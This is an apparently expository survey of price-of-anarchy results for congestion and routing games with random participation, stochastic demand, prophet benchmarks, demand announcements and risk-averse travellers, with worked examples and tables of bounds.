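The condition for known demand implies this one if we replace m with a binomial number of travellers and take expected values. Doing the same to k in this condition gives the condition for the ordinary planner. For every p, the worst-case prophet ratio therefore lies between PoA(p) and the PoA for known demand. Cominetti and colleagues proved that this ratio equals the smallest λ/(1 − μ) for any class of nonnegative, nondecreasing costs. The value also applies to mixed and correlated equilibria, and to players with different probabilities if p is the largest of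 them.

### The exact bound for affine costs

For the cost x, the condition becomes

k(1 + pm) ≤ λk² + μ · pm(1 − p + pm).

As with the ordinary planner, any solution with λ ≥ 1 also works for all affine costs. At p = 1 the inequality is that of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, and the bound is 5/2.

When p is close to 0, we can write y for the average load pm and ignore the remaining p. The condition is then k(1 + y) ≤ λk² + μ(y + y²). With λ = 4/3 and μ = 1/3, three times the right side minus three times the left side is

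y² + (1 − 3k)y + 4k² − 3k.

For k = 0 this is y² + y, and for k = 1 it is (y − 1)². For k ≥ 2 it has no real roots, so it is positive. The limiting bound is therefore (4/3)/(2/3) = 2. The expression is zero, leaving no slack, at k = y = 1, where the prophet sends exactly one traveller over a link that carries one traveller on average in equilibrium.

For positive p, these values of λ and μ narrowly fail, because the expression is −p instead of 0 at k = y = 1. If 1/p is a whole number, raising λ to (4 + p)/3 is enough. For k = 1, the expression then becomes (y − 1)(y − 1 − p), which is negative only if m lies strictly between 1/p and 1/p + 1. These are consecutive whole numbers, so m cannot lie between them, and the bound is 2 + p/2.

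The general solution uses the same trick. Pick a whole number ℓ ≥ 1 and choose λ and μ so that, for k = 1, the two sides of the condition are equal at both m = ℓ and m = ℓ + 1. Their difference is then μp²(m − ℓ)(m − ℓ − 1), which is never negative for whole m. This requires

μ = 1/(1 + 2ℓp) and λ = 1 + ℓ(ℓ + 1)p²/(1 + 2ℓp).

For k ≥ 2 the difference is positive at every m. Each ℓ therefore gives a valid bound, and the theorem states that the best of them is exact:

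prophet PoA(p) = min over ℓ = 1, 2, 3, … of 1 + (ℓ + 1)p/2 + 1/(2ℓp).

The best ℓ is roughly 1/p. More precisely, it is the ℓ for which p lies between 1/√(ℓ(ℓ + 1)) and 1/√(ℓ(ℓ − 1)). For p above 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the best ℓ is 1.

| Participation probability p | Best ℓ | Prophet PoA(p) | PoA(p), ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.13 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.67 |
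| 0.75 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.07 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.46 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Random participation lowers the ratio much less when the benchmark is a prophet, since the prophet ratio never falls below 2. Its graph has infinitely many kinks, one wherever the best ℓ changes, and they get closer together as p approaches 0. As p increases through each kink, the slope drops from 1 to 0.

As with the ordinary planner, the limit at p = 0 requires ever larger games. With n players and affine costs, the bound 1 + (n − 1)p also holds when the comparison is with a prophet, because each player's cost in the prophet's routing is at least what it would be if they travelled the same route alone.

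### Games that attain the bound

Cominetti and colleagues adapted a construction by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias to show that the bound is exact. It has n players and m buckets of resources, where m is now close to np, so there are about as many buckets as travellers on a typical day. Each player can use either all the resources in one bucket or a selfish strategy that takes some from every bucket.

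Every bucket contains one resource for each group of ℓ players and one for each group of ℓ + 1 players. A player's selfish strategy consists of every resource, across all buckets, whose group includes that player. If everyone plays the selfish strategy, each resource is used by either ℓ or ℓ + 1 players, the two values at which the smoothness condition holds with equality. Costs are linear, with one slope for each group size. The slopes are set so that a player's cost does not change when that player alone switches from the selfish strategy to any bucket, which makes the selfish profile an equilibrium.

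A prophet, who knows who travels, can give almost every traveller a separate resource. When n is large and ℓ = 1/p is a whole number, resources chosen by ℓ players and those chosen by ℓ + 1 players have equal weight, measured by their slopes. The first kind has an average load of 1 and an expected squared load of 2 − p. The second has an average load of 1 + p and an expected squared load of 2 + 2p. The mean of the two expected squared loads is 2 + p/2, compared with 1 for the prophet.

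In the same games, an ordinary planner does best by assigning 1/p players to each bucket, because the selfish strategies put at least as much total load on the resources as the buckets do, and spreading a given load evenly minimizes the total expected squared load. Under this assignment, each resource has an average load of 1 and an expected squared load of 2 − p. The worst-case ratio therefore splits into an information gap and a factor due to selfishness. At p = 1/2, both are 1.5. At p = 0.1, the information gap is 1.9 and the selfishness factor is only 1.08, so when people rarely travel, nearly all of the loss in these games comes from not knowing who is on the road.

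### Parallel links

The bucket games are congestion games but not routing games, and *Ordinary and Prophet Planning* leaves open whether road networks can attain the prophet bound for p < 1. This is difficult because the prophet needs enough alternative routes to spread any set of travellers evenly.

For small p, however, parallel links come close. Take m links with cost x and m/p players, where 1/p is a whole number. Every pure equilibrium puts 1/p players on each link, as the ordinary planner would, and the expected social cost is 2 − p per link. On a typical day about m people travel, and a prophet gives nearly all of them separate links, at a cost of about 1 per link. With 100 links, 1,000 players and p = 0.1, the equilibrium costs 190 and the prophet's routing about 108, so the ratio is 1.77. As m grows with p fixed, the ratio tends to 2 − p, which is 1.9 in this example.

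The worst-case prophet ratio for routing games therefore tends to 2 as p falls to 0, just as it does for congestion games in general. The example also gives a lower bound on the PoS against a prophet, which Cominetti and colleagues leave as an open question. All pure equilibria on these links have the same cost, so the prophet PoS is at least 2 − p, and it also tends to 2. When everyone is certain to travel, it is 1.577. So the best equilibrium can be worse relative to a prophet's routing when travel is rare than when it is certain, whereas PoS(p) for the ordinary planner never rises as p falls.

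Steeper costs widen the gap. If the links have cost x^d, then as p tends to 0 each link carries a Poisson load X with mean 1, and its expected social cost is E[X^(d+1)]. This is a Bell number, the number of ways to divide a set of d + 1 objects into groups, and it equals 5 for d = 2, 15 for d = 3 and 52 for d = 4. Cominetti and colleagues proved that the prophet PoA for polynomials of degree d is at least this Bell number in the limit. Against an ordinary planner, the corresponding limits are 1.626, 1.896 and 2.151.

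These large ratios arise on links that carry one traveller on average, where a second traveller doubles the load. On busier links, a prophet gains much less from knowing exactly who travels. With cost x and a whole number y of expected travellers per link, the ratio on many parallel links tends to 1 + (1 − p)/y. For y = 100, the ratio is at most 1.01 with cost x and about 1.10 with cost x⁴. These figures assume that people decide independently whether to travel. When bad weather keeps many people at home at once, loads vary more and the prophet can gain more from knowing who travels.

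### Choosing a benchmark

Comparing the players with the ordinary planner, who has the same information, isolates the effect of selfishness. If the ratio is 1, nobody with that information could have planned better. This benchmark also suits policies that have to be set in advance, such as default routes or the fixed charge for driving in central London. On the parallel links above, fixed tolls could not lower the total travel time, although the prophet ratio is close to 2.

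The prophet is the natural benchmark for a system with live data. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning* mentions navigation services that locate drivers through their phones, tolls that change with traffic, and self-driving cars that a central operator could route directly. A bound against a prophet is also stronger, since it holds against any planner who knows less. But a prophet learns the full list of travellers before anyone sets out, which no traffic service can do when people leave home at different times. A planner with partial information falls between the ordinary planner and the prophet.

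A high prophet ratio does not imply that publishing the list of travellers would help, though it would in the opening example. Players who knew that both were travelling would use different links, since sharing the first link would cost each of them 2, while the other link costs 1.6. If they did not randomise, their expected cost would equal the prophet's, which is 1.15.

In other games, the same information can make the worst equilibrium worse. In the earlier example, two players can each take a direct link with cost x, or cross over to the other's link at an additional cost of 1. When p < 1 and neither knows whether the other is travelling, both go direct, which is optimal. If they learn that both are travelling, both crossing over also becomes an equilibrium, with a total cost of 4 instead of 2. At p = 1/2, the expected social cost of the worst equilibrium rises from 1 to 1.5.

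## Random total demand in continuous traffic

When each traveller is a negligible share of traffic and decides independently whether to travel, absences average out and total demand is almost constant. Real traffic varies more, because holidays, weather and school terms affect many people at once. A simple model of this variation makes the total demand D random and keeps the fraction of travellers on each route the same every day.

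*Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demands* (Wang, Doan and Chen, 2018) proved that in such a model the PoA for affine costs can grow without limit as demand becomes more variable. This seems to contradict the results for Bernoulli games and for correlated participation, where uncertainty never raises the worst-case ratio against an ordinary planner. The difference comes from how the paper defines a traveller's expected cost.

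### Fixed shares of a random demand

In this model, each pair of origin and destination has a random demand D with mean d, standard deviation σ and coefficient of variation θ = σ/d, independent of the other pairs' demands. All travellers of a pair use the same probabilities to choose among its routes. Each traveller is negligibly small, so a route chosen with probability q carries exactly qD, and the flows on all of a pair's routes rise and fall together.

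Let V_e be the random load on link e. The shares are an equilibrium if every route in use has the lowest expected cost, where the expected cost of a link is E[c_e(V_e)]. An ordinary planner, who fixes the shares before learning the demand, chooses them to minimise the expected social cost, E[Σ_e V_e · c_e(V_e)].

With an affine cost ax + b and a mean load v, the expected cost of a link is av + b. Travellers therefore behave as if demand always equalled its mean. The social cost of the link also includes the variance of its load. With a single origin and destination this variance is θ²v², and the social cost is

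(1 + θ²)av² + bv.

For this case, Wang and colleagues obtained the exact worst-case ratio:

PoA = 4(1 + θ²)²/(3 + 4θ²).

It is 4/3 when demand is constant, 1.56 at θ = 1/2 and 2.29 at θ = 1, and it grows roughly like θ² for larger θ.

The proof extends Roughgarden and Tardos's argument, which uses half the equilibrium flow. At θ = 1/2, for example, the fraction is 0.4 instead, because the planner's marginal costs at 0.4 of the equilibrium flow equal the travellers' expected costs at the full flow. This reduced flow is therefore optimal for 0.4 of the traffic, and it costs at least 0.16 of the equilibrium social cost. Sending the other 0.6 of the traffic adds at least 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 of the equilibrium cost, whichever routes the planner chooses. The optimum is therefore at least 0.64 of the equilibrium cost, so the ratio is at most 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56.

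When several pairs share a link, their independent fluctuations partly cancel. If all pairs have the same θ and at most n of them can use any one link, the bound is

4(1 + θ²)(n + θ²)/(3n + 4θ²).

At θ = 1/2, the PoA bound rises from 1.56 for n = 1 to 1.67 for very large n. Wang and colleagues conclude that network topology affects the PoA when demand is random, although they showed that the bound is tight only for n = 1.

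### Steeper costs and normal demand

For polynomial costs, higher moments of the demand matter too. Write M_j for E[D^j]/d^j, which is 1 for constant demand, and take its largest value over all pairs. For positive demand and polynomials of degree at most m, the bound is the largest value over j from 0 to m of

1/[1/M_(j+1) − (j/(j + 1)) · (M_j/M_(j+1)) · (M_j/(j + 1))^(1/j)],

where the j = 0 term is 1. The proof works only if M_m is below 1.889 for degree 2, 1.754 for degree 3 and 1.649 for degree 4. Demand spread uniformly between 1 and b always meets the condition for degree 2, but for degree 4 it does so only if b is at most 3.56.

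This bound is very loose near the edge of its range. If demand is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 times its mean, the bound for degree 4 is 18.5. With a single origin and destination, every load is proportional to D, so we know the load's moments exactly. The same method then gives 2.54, compared with 2.151 for constant demand.

Wang and colleagues derived sharper bounds for normally distributed demand, which transport planners often assume. With one origin and destination, their bound is exact for every θ. At θ = 0.2 and degree 4, it is 2.37. If five origin-destination pairs can share a link, the method covers degree 4 only up to θ = 0.394. The normal distribution also allows negative demand, so the assumption is reasonable only when θ is small.

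### A random number of whole players

Wang, Doan and Chen (2020), in *Atomic congestion games with random players*, replaced the continuous flow with a random whole number of players for each pair, always at least one. Players of the same pair use the same mixed strategy, and so do those whom the planner directs. For affine costs, averaging Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's inequality over the random loads gives

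C(s) ≤ (1 + θ²) · [(5/3)·C(t) + (1/3)·C(s)],

where s is an equilibrium, t is optimal and θ is the largest coefficient of variation. The ratio is therefore at most 5(1 + θ²)/(2 − θ²) when θ² is below 2. This is 5/2 for known demand and 3.57 at θ = 1/2.

A different estimate, which holds for every θ, shows that the ratio r satisfies r ≤ (1 + θ²)(√r + 1). The published solution of this inequality omits a factor of 1 + θ² before a square root, so it is too low when θ > 0. At θ = 1/2, the published solution gives 3.31, but the inequality implies only r ≤ 3.63, so 3.57 remains the better bound.

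Wang and colleagues get their lower bound from a two-link network whose ratio approaches the formula for continuous traffic, which gives 1.56 at θ = 1/2. We get a higher bound by taking the triangle with four players who always travel and adding a separate link with random demand and negligible cost. The ratio is then close to 2.5, so the worst case at θ = 1/2 lies between 2.5 and 3.57.

### Averaging over days or over travellers

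In both models, the bounds rise with θ because the expected cost is an average over days. People who travel only some of the time are more likely to travel on busy days, so the average trip is slower than a trip on an average day.

Take Pigou's network with costs x and 1, and let D be 1/2 or 3/2 with equal chance. The mean is 1, E[D²] is 1.25 and θ is 1/2. If a fraction q of travellers uses the first link, the expected social cost is

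1.25q² + (1 − q).

The planner chooses q = 0.4, which costs 0.8.

If travellers average over days, the first link has an expected cost of q · E[D] = q. This is never more than 1, so everyone uses that link. The expected social cost is E[D²] = 1.25, and the ratio is 1.25/0.8 = 1.5625, which equals the bound of Wang and colleagues for this θ.

Now average over travellers. A busy day has three times as many trips as a quiet one, so three quarters of all trips take place on busy days. The average cost of a trip on the first link is

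q · (3/4 · 3/2 + 1/4 · 1/2) = 1.25q.

In equilibrium this equals 1, so q = 0.8. Every traveller then has an average cost of 1, the expected social cost is 1, and the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The day-averaged equilibrium would not last if people learned from their own trips. With everyone on the first link, the average cost per trip there is 1.25, and travellers would do better on the other link. Averaging over days is right for someone who travels every day, but if demand varies, not everyone travels every day.

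The 2018 paper averages over days. The 2020 paper describes its expected costs as conditional on taking part, but its formulas keep the original distribution of demand. A player therefore expects d − 1 others from the same pair, whereas an active player in a Bernoulli game expects d − p. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, by Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, averages over travellers, as Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder did for correlated participation.

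The classical bounds hold again when costs are averaged over travellers, because the variational inequality then holds for expected costs and the rest of the proof for known demand applies on every link and every day. For affine costs, the ratio is at most 4/3 for any distribution of demand, even if the demands of different pairs are correlated. The usual bounds for polynomial costs also hold, without any condition on the moments of D.

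### The demand that a traveller meets

With affine costs and one origin and destination, we can go further and replace the random demand with a constant one. Averaged over travellers, a link with mean load v costs (1 + θ²)av + b, which is its ordinary cost at load (1 + θ²)v. The equilibrium shares, the optimal shares and the ratio of social costs are therefore the same as for a constant demand of

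(1 + θ²)d = E[D²]/E[D].

This is the total demand on the day of an average trip. In the example it is 1.25, compared with 1 on an average day. To find the ratio for random demand, we only need to know how the network's PoA depends on a constant demand μ.

In Pigou's network, the PoA is 1 for μ up to 1/2, because everyone uses the first link both in equilibrium and under the planner. It then rises to 4/3 at μ = 1 and falls as μ/(μ − 1/4) beyond that, reaching 1.25 at μ = 1.25.

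If travellers and the planner both know each day's demand, the PoA is 1 on days with demand 1/2 and 1.2 on days with demand 3/2. The table compares the resulting expected costs with those for unknown demand.

| Travellers' information and expected cost | Equilibrium cost | Planner's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand unknown, average over days | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| Demand unknown, average over travellers | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
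| Demand known to travellers and planner | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1.17 |

### How the price of anarchy changes with demand

In many networks, selfish routing is nearly harmless when traffic is very light or very heavy. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2020) proves that the PoA tends to 1 in both limits for all polynomial costs, on any network with any number of origins and destinations. Some condition on the costs is necessary, because the paper also gives a network with three links and smooth, convex costs whose PoA stays away from 1 at every demand.

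Between these limits, the PoA can rise and fall several times. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) studies this for networks with one origin and one destination. With affine costs, the equilibrium changes linearly with demand except at breakpoints, where the set of lowest-cost routes changes. Between two breakpoints, the PoA rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so it can reach its maximum only at a breakpoint.

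Roughgarden and Tardos's proof uses the fact that half the equilibrium flow is optimal for half the traffic, which helps explain why. The planner therefore starts using a new route at half the demand at which selfish travellers do, and the loss can grow until they start using it too.

Cominetti and colleagues illustrate this with two Braess networks, one inside the other. The PoA is 1 in light traffic, rises to 1.14 at demand 1, returns to 1 at demand 2, climbs to 1.26 at demand 4 and is 1 again from demand 14 onwards. Travellers abandon one route at demand 2 and return to it at demand 8. By nesting more networks, they obtained on the order of 2^(n/2) breakpoints with n routes. A series-parallel network, built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, never has more breakpoints than links. For other costs, the maximum PoA need not be at a breakpoint. Two parallel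 links with costs x and 1 + x² have a PoA of 1 at demand 3 and a peak at some higher demand, although the set of cheapest routes no longer changes.

With several origins and destinations, demand is a vector with one entry for each pair. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on the costs, the PoA is differentiable except on a set of demand vectors with volume zero. If demand has a continuous distribution, a day's demand falls in this set with probability 0. With affine costs, the set lies on finitely many flat pieces that divide the space of demands into regions. Within any region where travellers use the same set of routes, the PoA is largest on the boundary.

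One example has three towns, A, B and C. Each unit of traffic incurs a cost of x on the links from A to B and from B to C, and x + 90 on the direct link from A to C, where x is the traffic on that link. The demand is 30 units from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. At equilibrium, all the traffic from A to C goes through B. That trip costs 90, the same as the empty direct link, so any extra demand would move some traffic onto the direct link. The total cost is 4,050 at equilibrium, but it would be 3,375, the minimum, if all 15 units took the direct link. The ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is therefore 6/5.

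They also computed equilibria for Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 links and 528 origin-destination pairs. They found that, as all demands grow in proportion, the optimum under affine costs has 247 breakpoints, each at exactly half the demand of an equilibrium breakpoint. Varying one pair's demand can produce a kink in the PoA even if that pair's travellers never change route, because the extra traffic causes other travellers to change theirs. In the region they plotted for affine costs, the PoA is at most 1.003.

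### Real route choices in Singapore

Price of anarchy ratios near 4/3 require routes that real drivers would hardly consider. In Pigou's network, the constant link takes infinitely longer than the other when both are empty.

In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) used location data from tens of thousands of commuters in Singapore, recorded every 13 seconds, to estimate which routes people consider. For close to 80% of commuters, these routes take less than twice as long as the fastest one when roads are empty. They then computed the worst-case PoA for continuous traffic when travellers and planner use only routes whose empty-road travel time is within a given multiple of the fastest route's.

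| Longest route allowed, relative to the fastest on empty roads | Affine, any network | Affine, separate routes | Degree 4, any network | Degree 4, separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The value 1.14 comes from a network of two parallel links with costs 1 + x and 2. One unit of traffic all takes the first link, at a total cost of 2. An even split would reduce the total to 7/4, so the ratio is 8/7. The ratio can be higher in networks where routes overlap, so the shape of the network matters once very long routes are excluded.

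With one origin and destination, these bounds also apply to random demand if we average over travellers. Random demand changes how quickly a link's expected cost rises with its mean load, but not its cost when empty. For example, if no route takes more than twice as long as the fastest on empty roads, the ratio for affine costs is at most 1.21, however variable the demand. The data support this factor-of-two limit for most commuters, but about a fifth consider longer routes.

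### Announcing the demand

A navigation service that measures traffic early in the day could tell everyone how busy the roads will be. In the Pigou example with demand 1/2 or 3/2, this information lowers the equilibrium cost from 1 to 0.875, because travellers then use the constant link only on busy days.

Griesbach and colleagues studied what such a service should announce. The service commits in advance to a rule for choosing a public signal, then observes the demand and sends the signal. Travellers update their beliefs and settle into an equilibrium. With a single origin and destination and affine costs, announcing the exact demand is always the best rule if the network is series-parallel. On every other network, a less informative rule is better for some costs and demands.

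As demand rises in a series-parallel network, travellers start using new routes but never have to abandon old ones, so the equilibrium travel time is a concave function of demand, rising more and more slowly. Without an announcement of the demand, travellers have the travel time for the average demand that they meet. With an announcement, they have the average of the travel times for the separate demands that they meet, which is never higher because the function is concave.

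An announcement can do harm in Braess's network. Let the links have the usual costs x, 1 and 0, and let demand be 1 on eight days out of nine and 4 on the ninth. The average traveller meets a demand of E[D²]/E[D] = 2. Without an announcement, an even split between the two outer routes is an equilibrium. Each traveller's average cost is then 2, and the expected social cost is 8/3 ≈ 2.67.

If the service announces the demand, everyone takes the shortcut on quiet days, and each traveller's cost is 2 instead of the 3/2 that they would have had on the outer routes. On busy days the travellers use the outer routes as before, for a total cost of 12. The expected social cost rises to

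(8/9) · 2 + (1/9) · 12 = 28/9 ≈ 3.11.

This kind of harm may be uncommon. Griesbach and colleagues computed the best signals for real road networks and found that announcing the exact demand was almost always optimal, even though the networks were not series-parallel.

### Planning for a predicted demand

A planner who has only a prediction of the demand can use it to adjust the links' costs. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) allow the planner to raise the cost of a link at chosen loads, for instance by delaying traffic, and count the added cost towards the social cost. For parallel links with affine costs, they designed a rule that achieves a ratio of 1 when the prediction is correct and at most 2 when it is wrong. They also proved that no rule with a ratio of 1 for correct predictions can guarantee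 less than 2 for wrong ones.

The rule leaves each link's cost unchanged up to its optimal load for the predicted demand. Above that load, it raises the cost to at least that of the highest-cost link in use, so no traveller gains by switching to a lower-cost link. When the prediction is correct, travellers keep to the optimal loads and incur no added delay.

A small error in predicted demand can trigger that delay for nearly everyone. Suppose two links have travel times x and 1 + x, and the predicted demand is 0.52. The optimum puts 0.51 on the first link and 0.01 on the second, where the travel time is 1.01. The rule therefore raises the first link's travel time to 1.01 for any load above 0.51. If demand is actually 0.53, extra traffic takes the first link, and everyone there has a travel time of 1.01 instead of about 0.5. The total travel time is 1.91 times the optimum. Without the rule,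 everyone would have used the first link, and the total would have been only 0.2% above the optimum.

To avoid such jumps, Christodoulou and colleagues also designed a rule that tolerates errors up to a chosen size, and its ratio grows gradually with the error. Planners without a forecast can instead use rules from earlier work for two links, which keep the ratio at or below 1.19 at every demand.

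## Travellers who do not judge routes by expected cost

All the bounds so far assume that travellers minimise their expected cost. Someone with a flight to catch may prefer a route that is slower on average but more predictable. Preferences like this change which routings are equilibria, but not how long trips take under a given routing. The usual proofs then fail because they use the same cost for a player's choice and for the social cost.

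### A delay that players can count on

*Stochastic Congestion Games with Risk-Averse Players*, by Angelidakis, Fotakis and Lianeas, studies Bernoulli games in which each player i also has a confidence level δ_i between 1/2 and 1. An active player's perceived cost is the smallest delay t such that the actual delay is at most t with probability at least δ_i. If ten players share a link whose delay equals the number of active players, and each is active with probability 0.1, an active player expects a delay of 1.9 but has a perceived cost of 4 if δ_i = 0.95 and 10 if δ_i = 1.

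These delays do not add up along a route as expected delays do, and the results cover only parallel links that are open to everyone. Whether a pure equilibrium must exist depends on how the players differ:

- If all players have the same participation probability and the same confidence level, the game is equivalent to an ordinary congestion game, as it is with expected costs, so a pure equilibrium exists.
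- If only the confidence levels differ, a pure equilibrium still exists, but there may be no potential function. In an example with three links and 57 players, three of the players make six switches, each of which lowers the switching player's perceived cost, and end up where they started.
- If only the participation probabilities differ, we can find an equilibrium by adding players in decreasing order of probability, each to the link with the lowest perceived cost. Nobody already on that link wants to leave, because they travel at least as often as the newcomer and so face no more traffic from others there than the newcomer does.

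The theorems do not cover players who differ in both respects.

For n players and affine costs, Angelidakis and colleagues proved that the PoA is at most 3n and that it can grow in proportion to n. In their example with n = 100, one link has cost x and 50 others each have cost 50x. Each player travels with probability 1/100 and has δ = 1, so each plans as if everyone will travel. Suppose 50 players choose the first link and the others each choose a separate link. Everyone perceives a cost of 50. Moving to the first link would raise this to 51, and moving to another player's link would raise it to 100, so the routing is an equilibrium.

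On average, half a traveller uses the 50 expensive links, at a cost of 50, which adds 25 to the expected social cost. The first link adds about 0.7. If a planner puts everyone on the first link, the expected social cost is 1.99, so the ratio is about 12.9. For large n, the same construction gives a ratio of roughly n/8.

The 5/2 bound does not apply because its proof assumes that no player can lower their expected cost by switching. Here, a player on an expensive link could lower their expected cost from 50 to 1.5 by switching to the first link, but does not move because of the remote chance of meeting 50 others there. If players minimise expected cost, the ratio on parallel links is at most 4/3.

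Players with δ = 1 choose the same routes regardless of the participation probability p. In this example, their equilibrium is optimal at p = 1, but the ratio of its cost to the optimal cost rises to 25.5 as p falls to 0. For a fixed number of players who minimise expected cost, the price of anarchy instead tends to 1 as p falls to 0.

The price of anarchy can grow with n only if confidence levels approach certainty. If δ has a fixed upper limit below 1, the perceived cost of a link is between half its expected cost and a constant multiple of it. Using these factors in the smoothness proof gives a bound that depends on the limit but not on n. In the example, a player with δ = 0.99 would perceive a cost of only 4 on the first link and would move there.

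Angelidakis and colleagues also considered players who always travel, but on links that may fail, and proved that the PoA is then unbounded even on parallel links. Players with a confidence level δ below 1 can take too much risk because they ignore the rarest delays. Suppose one link costs 1 with probability 0.95 and M otherwise, while another always costs 2. A player with δ = 0.9 perceives a cost of 1 on the unreliable link and takes it, however large M is.

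*Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games* (2020) proposes three other rules for choosing a route when travel times are random. Players maximise the chance of being on the fastest route, minimise a combination of mean and variance, or minimise the expected delay in the worst cases. The paper proves that equilibria exist for all three, but leaves bounds on the PoA open.

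### Planning for a range of loads

*Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (Meir and Parkes, 2014) models uncertainty without probabilities. In its model of continuous traffic, travellers are told the correct load x on each link, perhaps by a traffic service, but believe that the true load could be anywhere between x/r and rx, where r ≥ 1 measures their uncertainty or caution.

A traveller who plans for the worst case chooses the route that would have the lowest cost if every load were at the top of its range. On a link with cost ax + b, where the load x could be as high as rx, this traveller perceives a cost of rax + b. When r = 2, this equals the marginal cost, 2ax + b, so the equilibrium is optimal. In Pigou's network with costs x and 1, for example, travellers perceive a cost of 2x on the first link and split evenly, which is optimal.

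Overestimating congestion therefore acts like a toll. On this link, a toll equal to the delay that a traveller causes others would be ax, and a worst-case planner behaves as if they had to pay r − 1 times that toll. A moderate r corrects some of travellers' usual neglect of the delay they cause others, but when r is above 2, they avoid congestible links too much.

Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, found the exact worst-case ratio for affine costs on any network:

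PoA = 4/(4r − r²) for 1 ≤ r ≤ 2;

PoA = r²/(4r − 4) for r ≥ 2.

The proof applies the variational inequality to perceived costs. Let f be the equilibrium load on a link with cost x and g the optimal load. Since perceived costs determine the equilibrium, adding rf(g − f) for every link to the true social cost cannot lower it. Each link then contributes

f² + rf(g − f) = rfg − (r − 1)f².

For r ≤ 2, this expression is at most g² + (1 − r/2)²f², because rfg ≤ g² + r²f²/4. The smoothness parameters are therefore λ = 1 and μ = (1 − r/2)², which give the first formula. For r ≥ 2, the expression is at most r²g²/(4r − 4), which gives the second formula. Constant terms in the costs do not change either bound.

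Meir and Parkes also considered travellers who minimise their worst-case regret, the most that their route could turn out to cost above the best alternative. In a Pigou network with costs ax and 1, the first link causes most regret if its load is at the top of the range, when it costs rax instead of 1. The second causes most regret if the first link's load is at the bottom of the range and its cost is only ax/r. A traveller is indifferent when

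rax − 1 = 1 − ax/r, or [(r + 1/r)/2]·ax = 1.

Regret-based planners therefore behave like worst-case planners with the smaller factor (r + 1/r)/2, because their fear of missing an empty road partly offsets their fear of a crowded one. They reach the optimum at r = 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73, whereas worst-case planners reach it at r = 2.

| Uncertainty r | PoA, worst-case cost | PoA, worst-case regret (Pigou networks only) |
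|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 1.57 |

Worst-case planning is no worse than exact knowledge for r up to 4. For regret, Meir and Parkes left open an upper bound for larger networks.

With steeper costs, the same r acts like a larger toll. If the cost is x⁴, doubling the load multiplies the perceived cost by 16, but the marginal cost is only five times the actual cost. Some overestimation can still help, as in a Braess network with costs x² and 1, where travellers with r = 3 avoid the shortcut and the ratio falls from 1.63 to 1.02.

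Travellers may also differ in their uncertainty. On parallel links with affine costs, if every r lies between 1 and 2, the ratio is at most the bound for the smallest r. Meir and Parkes first stated their result on mixed populations for all affine networks, but withdrew the general claim after Brown and Marden found a counterexample.

On other networks, a few travellers with mistaken perceptions can greatly raise everyone else's costs. Suppose the two congestible links in a Braess network each have cost (2x)^50 at load x, and all other links are free. If travellers split evenly between the outer routes, everyone has a cost of 1. If 10% of them take the shortcut and use both congestible links, the load on each rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and everyone else's cost rises to about 117. In series-parallel networks, by contrast, travellers of one type never do worse than they would if everyone were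 of their type.

### The price of risk aversion

In *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014) defined the price of risk aversion to separate the effect of caution from that of selfishness. It is the worst-case ratio of the social cost at a risk-averse equilibrium to the social cost at a risk-neutral equilibrium, where travellers minimise expected delay.

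In one model of continuous traffic, each link has a random delay, independent of the others. Each traveller chooses a route that minimises the mean delay plus γ times the variance of the delay, where γ measures risk aversion. On every link, the variance of the delay is at most κ times its mean.

Suppose two parallel links have mean delays (1 + γκ)x and 1, and only the second link's delay varies, with variance κ. Risk-neutral travellers use both links and have a mean delay of 1. Risk-averse travellers perceive a cost of 1 + γκ on the second link, so they all take the first, where the delay is also 1 + γκ. The ratio of the risk-averse to the risk-neutral mean delay is therefore 1 + γκ.

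Risk aversion can also help if the congestible link is the one with variable delay. In Pigou's network with mean delays x and 1, let the first link have variance κx and let γκ = 1. Travellers perceive a cost of 2x on that link and split evenly, which lowers the social cost from 1 to 3/4. The price of risk aversion does not reflect such gains because it measures the worst case.

For one origin and one destination, Nikolova and Stier-Moses proved that the ratio is at most 1 + ηγκ for any nondecreasing mean delays, where η depends on the network. To see where η comes from, call a link "forward" if it carries at least as much traffic in the risk-neutral equilibrium z as in the risk-averse equilibrium x, and "backward" otherwise. There is always a path from origin to destination that follows forward links in their own direction and backward links against theirs. Let F and B be the total mean delays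 on its forward and backward links. With one unit of traffic, the equilibrium conditions imply

C(x) ≤ (1 + γκ)·F(x) − B(x) and C(z) ≥ F(z) − B(z).

Forward links are no busier in x than in z, and backward links are busier, so F(x) ≤ F(z) and B(x) ≥ B(z). Hence C(x) ≤ C(z) + γκ·F(z). Each unbroken run of forward links has a delay of at most C(z) in the risk-neutral equilibrium. If the path has η such runs, then F(z) ≤ η·C(z), which gives the bound C(x) ≤ (1 + γκη)·C(z).

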